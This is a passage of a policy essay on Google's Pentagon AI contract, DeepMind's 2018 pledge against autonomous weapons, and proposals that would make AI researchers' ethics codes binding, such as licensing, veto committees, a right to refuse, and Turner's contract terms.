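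These numbers are very small compared with the 31% of AI researchers who said in the 2019 survey that they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer worked on lethal autonomous weapons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google's contract permits many uses and nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether an autonomous weapon is among them. Others may also have left without giving a public reason. Still, researchers who meant what they said in 2019 had good cause to at least threaten to leave, and few seem to have done so.

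Employees disagreed about what the departures would achieve. One told the BBC that many motivated people might leave, but that Google had a "pipeline" of people early in their careers who could replace them. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that a new Gemini model was months late, and that some people at the company partly blamed low morale. But several top researchers had also left for rival AI companies, and there is no evidence of how much the Pentagon deal contributed to the delay.

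Google told the BBC that it reviews every public sector contract through a consistent process, under its AI principles and its rules on acceptable use. It also said that employees have safe ways to raise concerns and that it has strict policies against retaliation.

### What the 2018 pledge changed

Turner thinks Google's contract appears to break the pledge that DeepMind, its founders and Dean signed in 2018. He argues that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons and that Google has given up the right to keep its models out of them. He thinks signers who disagree should explain why staying at Google is consistent with the pledge, those who no longer believe in the pledge should say so, and the rest should leave the company.

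Whether the signers broke the pledge is hard to settle because its word "support" is vague. Google hasn't agreed to build an autonomous weapon, and a supplier of general-purpose software can't be responsible for everything its customers do. But DeepMind, unlike most suppliers, had promised to stay away from autonomous weapons, and Google then accepted a contract under which it may never learn whether that promise has been kept. Turner's case that the signers owe the public an explanation is stronger than his case that they broke their word.

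Turner reports that Hassabis's answer is for people with concerns to stay and help to decide. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety rules that did not depend on trust, and later focused on building trust and having a seat "at the table". He has also argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner asks what Hassabis has achieved with that seat, but concedes that he may have prevented something worse. Outsiders can't check, because any such success would have happened in private.

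There is no public evidence that Dean left Google in August 2026 because of the Pentagon deal, although his departure may look like keeping the promise he had signed. He and three prominent colleagues were starting a company, Discovery Loop, and he told The New York Times that he wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discovery. Google will invest in the company and sell it cloud services, and a protester would not usually take his employer's money for his next venture. The announcement came the same day that Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

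Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and guesses from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never made the threat. The lack of limits is weak evidence for this, because Pichai might have refused to give way even to Dean, especially since the Pentagon was demanding the same clause from everyone.

Elon Musk also signed the pledge, and his company xAI supplies the Pentagon with its model Grok. Stuart Russell, another signer, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. In February 2026 he told a conference that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was an "extortion racket". According to Turner, Russell also agreed to seek a statement from the association that ran the conference and promised a poll of its members, but neither appeared. Russell did not break the pledge, which doesn't oblige signers to speak up in every dispute.

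There is some evidence that earlier protests made the Pentagon cautious about Google. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some officials were reluctant to depend on the company because it had abandoned Maven in 2018. The court brief added to their doubts, according to a former official, and some feared that Google would sign a deal and then back out. These sources were anonymous. The reluctance didn't last, and Google had its contract less than six weeks later.

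If the report is right, the protests of 2018 were still affecting the Pentagon's choice of suppliers eight years later. The pledge probably had less influence. Officials remembered that Google had dropped a contract, which is a more convincing sign of what a company might do than a list of signatures. Dean's name on the brief may have worried them because he was a senior executive, whether or not they knew he had signed the pledge.

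Google also reportedly withdrew from a Pentagon drone project in 2026 after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal is the clearest sign that some limit on weapons work survived the revision of Google's principles, and DeepMind's pledge may have influenced the reviewers. The reviewers could see that this project involved drones, but under an "all lawful uses" contract, the Pentagon can apply Gemini to a new weapon without sending Google a proposal to review.

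## What would make a researchers' code binding

Suppose the researcher who made a language model better at extracting facts from documents is an engineer at an AI company. She reads in a newspaper that the military uses the model to rank targets under a classified contract with an "all lawful uses" clause, and that officers approve each strike. She wants to know whether this is true and how long the officers take to decide. If the answers are bad, she wants to stop contributing and tell somebody who can act on it. The ACM and IEEE codes give her almost no help. Her case is a hard test for the main proposals to give a code more force.

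### Licensing researchers

A government could make it illegal to build certain AI systems without a licence, and a board could then enforce a code by taking licences away. Some American states already license software engineers, but few engineers have shown interest. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and ACM opposed the idea the following year. The national council that writes engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019 because only 81 people had taken it since 2013. Many states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers or the federal government from licensing, and defence contractors would surely ask for the same treatment.

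General licensing would be expensive, since hundreds of thousands of people who never work on weapons would have to pay fees and take exams. It would also keep out self-taught programmers. A state that wanted military AI work done could protect licensees from discipline by their own board, as American states did for doctors who assist with executions.

A narrower licence would be much less burdensome. The law could require a licensed engineer to sign off the software in each weapon, as one signs the drawings for a bridge. That engineer would have a clear chance to refuse. But the engineer who improved document extraction would never be asked to sign anything, and the licensing board would have no access to the classified contract.

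### Refusing papers

Conference organisers and journal editors can enforce a rule on the authors who submit to them, as NeurIPS nominally does with its clause about lethality. Sahoo and colleagues also propose that authors fill in a form listing foreseeable military uses of their work. Authors could attach conditions to a paper, such as no use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the field would treat it as unethical to break those conditions when building on the paper.

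Requiring authors to disclose military uses when they submit papers would take little beyond reviewers' time, but authors could easily evade the rule by leaving the use off the form or publishing elsewhere. Researchers don't submit classified targeting systems to conferences at all. If the engineer wrote a paper on document extraction, reviewers would rightly accept it.

Researchers can put more pressure on an institution that needs their cooperation. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. As a university, KAIST depended on foreign colleagues in a way that Hanwha did not. Within days its president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott. He denied that KAIST had ever planned to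 develop such weapons, so the researchers may have won a promise without changing the university's plans.

Excluding people because of their employer can also split a field. In May 2019, because of American sanctions, IEEE barred staff of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban within days, after Chinese researchers protested.

### Licences that forbid military use

A developer who releases a model for anyone to download can forbid military use in the licence and sue users who ignore it, but this may not stop them, and the developer can later lift the ban. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the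 model back. Days later it gave permission to use Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, which might otherwise have obeyed the ban.

That is only one case, and there is no reliable count of how often users break such licences. A company whose lawyers read the terms may choose another model, and nobody outside the company would notice.

Sahoo and colleagues want the websites that host models to help enforce restrictions on their use. Users would certify that they accept the restrictions before downloading a model, and the site could block known violators. But they acknowledge that anyone who has a copy can share it elsewhere. American law also limits enforcement, because a copyright owner can sue the federal government for money but can't get a court order to make it stop using the model. Developers who restrict use also can't meet the usual definition of open-source software,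 which excludes licences that forbid a field of activity.

None of this would help the engineer, because her company sells access to its model and doesn't offer it for download. The contract governs how the military can use the model, and it already allows anything lawful.

### A committee with a veto

Sahoo and colleagues' main proposal is to give committees the power to stop the transfer or deployment of research, though not the research itself. They sketch a university committee of three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. A veto would require five votes. The committee would review defence grants, technology licences, deployment contracts and model releases. For a grant, university staff would have 10 days to describe the risks, and the committee would have 30 days to decide. The university could not punish anyone for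 using the veto and would cover their legal costs. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would reconsider each veto every year.

The closest precedent is the ethics boards that review American research on human subjects. These boards can stop a study before it starts, and universities without one lose federal research money. Sahoo and colleagues want funders to attach a similar condition to AI grants. They include DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the funders that could impose it, but DARPA has little reason to pay for committees that could reject its own projects. A civilian funder such as the National Science Foundation is more plausible, although, like DARPA, it answers to the president.

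They support the proposal with a model of competing institutions. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average is *r̄*. With the default values, its payoff is

*U* = 0.8(1 − *r*)*r̄* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*².

The terms represent the gain from taking work that others refuse, the prestige of behaving ethically and the cost of restraint. The institution does best with *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*r̄*) / 1.2, as long as this isn't negative, so it holds back less when its competitors hold back more. If all the institutions choose the same level, that level is 0.15.

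When the committee has a veto, the model sets restraint at whatever level the committee enforces. It offers a reason why voluntary restraint might be low, but it can't show that a veto would work, because it assumes that nobody gets around the committee. In practice, a university could fill the committee with people who like defence work, or professors could take a project to a private company. A grant also goes ahead if the committee doesn't decide in time, so a project's supporters might only need to delay the vote.

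Sahoo and colleagues expect universities to lose some licensing income. Their other losses depend on what triggers a veto, which the paper defines inconsistently. One trigger is "credible military integration", which would cover supply software as well as targeting. A sample rule for the committee is much narrower, concerning autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

The engineer's case fits the broad trigger but probably not the narrow one, since officers approve each strike. Her company would also have to set up a committee. Sahoo and colleagues do not discuss classified contracts, and a committee that includes members of the public and publishes its decisions could hardly review one.

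### A right to refuse

A law or an employment contract can protect people who refuse military work without requiring anyone else to refuse it, and courts would enforce that protection against employers. Since 1967, British law has let medical staff refuse to take part in abortions. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this right covers only hands-on participation, so two midwives who objected to supervising colleagues during abortions lost their case. If courts interpreted a law on refusing military work the same way, it would protect an engineer who refused to install a model in a targeting system, but not one who refused to improve the model in general.

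Staff at DeepMind in London are trying to negotiate an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, as Fortune (2026) reported. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, after 98% of those voting in one union's internal ballot supported the move, according to Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties*. They also want the company to restore its old commitment against AI weapons and to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI.

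Google turned down the request but offered talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. About 1,000 staff would be covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

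Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that management thinks staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts they work on. The law mostly supports management, because when the committee imposes recognition on an employer, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions could therefore win the ballot and still be unable to make Google discuss a right to refuse.

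Staff could threaten to strike instead, and the unions' campaign already includes "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes over working conditions but not purely political ones, so a strike for a right to refuse would probably have stronger legal protection than one to end the Pentagon contract.

An employer that grants researchers the right to refuse military work can still undermine it by denying promotions to those who use it. The effect on the employer depends on how many people refuse. If only a few do, the employer can move them to other teams, and the military work continues.

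The right would be awkward for the engineer to use because she has no military project to refuse, and she could lose her job if she refused to work on the general model. She might not be free to explain her reasons either, if her contract has a lifelong ban on criticism like the one in Sofia Liguori's contract at DeepMind. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration in London about such limits. Steinhorn says the company is now looking to change the clause because of Liguori's campaign.

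### Turner's contract terms

Alex Turner wrote the most detailed proposal while trying to influence Google's Pentagon deal. His *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* sets two standards for a company's sales to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. The first requires a person to exercise "appropriate human control" over each decision to use force, except in systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The second bars anyone from using the company's AI to profile people from bulk data unless those people are already under individual investigation, with some exceptions in war zones.

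Seven people would check contracts against these standards. At least four would be AI researchers or developers, two would come from the teams that handle government work and one from outside AI research. They could not block a contract, but if they found that one broke a standard, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could decide to go ahead anyway, and would have to explain why in writing. A yearly report to AI staff would include the number of overrides. Management could dissolve the group only after giving 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

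The standard on force fits the engineer's case better than most red lines do, because it covers software that proposes targets. An officer's approval is not enough if the system produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to judge them properly. The reviewers would consider how many recommendations each officer handles and how long each decision takes, which is what the engineer wants to know.

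She could report the newspaper story anonymously, and compliance staff would assess it within ten working days. If the reviewers then took the maximum time allowed for a new contract, the chief scientist might not decide whether to override them until nearly seven weeks after her report. That is far too slow for a war like the one in Iran, so the procedure is better suited to preventing a bad contract than to stopping a use already under way.

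Employees assigned to a government deployment could also ask whether it complied. They would get an answer within ten working days, and if management had overridden a finding, they could stop working on the deployment without losing their jobs. But the engineer works on the general model and isn't assigned to any deployment, so she probably couldn't exercise this right. Turner could fix that by extending the right to everyone whose work goes into the model. A single override might then allow thousands of people to stop work. That risk would give the company a strong reason to listen to its reviewers, but an even stronger one to reject the terms in the first place.

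| Proposal | What the engineer could find out | What she could refuse | Where she could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Nothing new | Signing off a weapon, if anyone asked her to | A licensing board without access to the contract |
| Refusal of papers | Nothing | Nothing at work | Conference organisers, who have no say over the contract |
| Model licence | Nothing | Nothing | The developer, which is her employer |
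| Veto committee | The outcome, if the committee could review and publish it | Little, since the veto belongs to the committee | The committee |
| Right to refuse | Nothing, unless the agreement requires disclosure | A named project, but probably not the general model | A union or ethics body, if her contract allows it |
| Turner's terms | Yearly numbers of overrides, but probably not the status of this contract | Work on a deployment, if she were assigned to it | Compliance staff, some with security clearance |

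The military customer could also ignore the terms. Tillipman explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Many AI deals seem to use a more flexible type of agreement, in which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If another contractor has built the model into its own product, the developer's agreement with the government may not govern how the military uses it.

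Turner tries to get around this with technical controls. The company would have to be able to monitor any use related to targeting and cut it off within 72 hours, so the model could not run on a disconnected military network. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he guesses that Google's model runs on such a network. If he is right, his terms would require a completely different arrangement, which the Pentagon would resist. Its January 2026 strategy calls for models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military use, and Google's contract reportedly requires the company to help adjust its safety filters on request.

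The review group would cost little, since seven people spending a fifth of their time on it and four full-time staff add up to fewer than six full-time jobs. Lost contracts would cost far more. Turner argues that the company would also gain some legal protection, and cites a $42 million verdict, upheld on appeal in 2026, against the contractor CACI over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Records of careful reviews might help a company in court, but if managers had overridden their reviewers, the records could help the other side. This is presumably why Turner would keep them under legal privilege.

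### Secrecy

Critics can object that no code works if the people who apply it aren't allowed to see the evidence. This objection is decisive against an ACM panel or a conference committee, which can't demand classified documents. It is weaker against a group inside the company, because two or three of Turner's reviewers would hold security clearances, examine the secret details and give the others an unclassified summary.

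Turner considers these summaries the company's own professional judgements, which the government has no power to classify. The government might disagree, because even a statement that a targeting system lacks proper human control could tell an enemy something useful. His terms would give a reviewer in such a dispute an independent lawyer and would not require her to risk prosecution. He would also have the company turn down any contract too secret to allow these checks.

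An engineer who learns of a military use of AI from a newspaper can repeat what the newspaper printed. If a colleague with a security clearance told her, passing it on could be a crime for both of them. A sensible code would have her speak first to a reviewer with a clearance, and her employer should make sure one is available.

### Replacement at home and abroad

Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its model. But he says Google could then have walked away, and that if Google had shown independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. A coalition would be much harder to replace than one company, though xAI's willingness to supply the Pentagon would have weakened the coalition from the start.

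Replacement abroad is a different problem because a Chinese laboratory won't supply the American military. The worry is that China's military will gain capabilities that America's lacks. People who oppose refusal sometimes argue both that another American company will do the work anyway and that refusing helps China, but these arguments conflict. If xAI can do the work just as well, Google's refusal does not weaken the United States. If nobody else can, the refusal does limit what the American military can do, and the concern about national defence deserves a serious answer.

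The best answer is to keep the rule narrow. Turner's terms, for example, exempt missile defence and do not restrict logistics or research on autonomous systems. Even a narrow rule can put a military at a disadvantage, because jamming makes it difficult for a person to approve every attack. Supporters have to argue that human control is worth this disadvantage even if a rival abandons that control.

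### Countries that punish refusal

A code restrains researchers most in countries where they are free to follow it. China's intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a Russian engineer who publicly refused a military project would take a serious risk. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that international societies and funders give legal support to researchers in countries with weak protections. This could help a researcher who loses a grant, but it would not free one who is imprisoned.

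In countries where researchers can be forced into military work, a code should not blame people who comply under threat. It could still discourage them from volunteering, and foreign colleagues could help those who want to leave. Neither measure would do much to restrain a determined government, which strengthens the case for treaties, since they at least bind the state. Researchers elsewhere still have reason to accept limits, because an engineer in London can decide that a weapon is wrong to build even if an engineer in Moscow is not free to act on the same judgment.

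### Disagreement about defence

AI researchers disagree about military work, so a professional body that ruled on it would take a side. The American Chemical Society did this in 1925, when it came out in favour of chemical weapons. A similar body for AI could oppose all military work one decade and promote it the next, depending on who won its elections.

A right to refuse largely avoids this problem. An engineer who thinks her country needs better targeting software can work on it, and her colleague can decline, without either having to convince the other. A duty to refuse needs much wider agreement, and judging by the 2019 survey, only the rule on lethal autonomous weapons would come close to having it. A professional society could put such a rule to a vote of all its members and require a large majority.

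Sahoo and colleagues answer worries about politics by proposing appeals, public records, fixed terms and predefined triggers. These would help against arbitrary decisions but do less about who gets to sit on the committee. Sahoo and colleagues want people from communities that military AI harms to have full votes, because they know things about its effects that engineers don't. But in a war with Iran, this could mean giving Iranian civilians a vote on American weapons, which no American government would accept. Those civilians might instead testify about what happened to them and leave the decision to others.

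The danger of imposing a political view is greatest with compulsory licensing, because dissenters can't leave the licensing body and keep working, as they could if they left ACM. Many American states require lawyers to join the bar association. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that a bar could spend compulsory fees on proposing ethical codes and disciplining members, but not on political causes unrelated to regulating the profession, and it gave a campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze as an example. A licensing body for AI could probably write a rule about what its members may build, but it would have to leave campaigning for a treaty to voluntary organisations.
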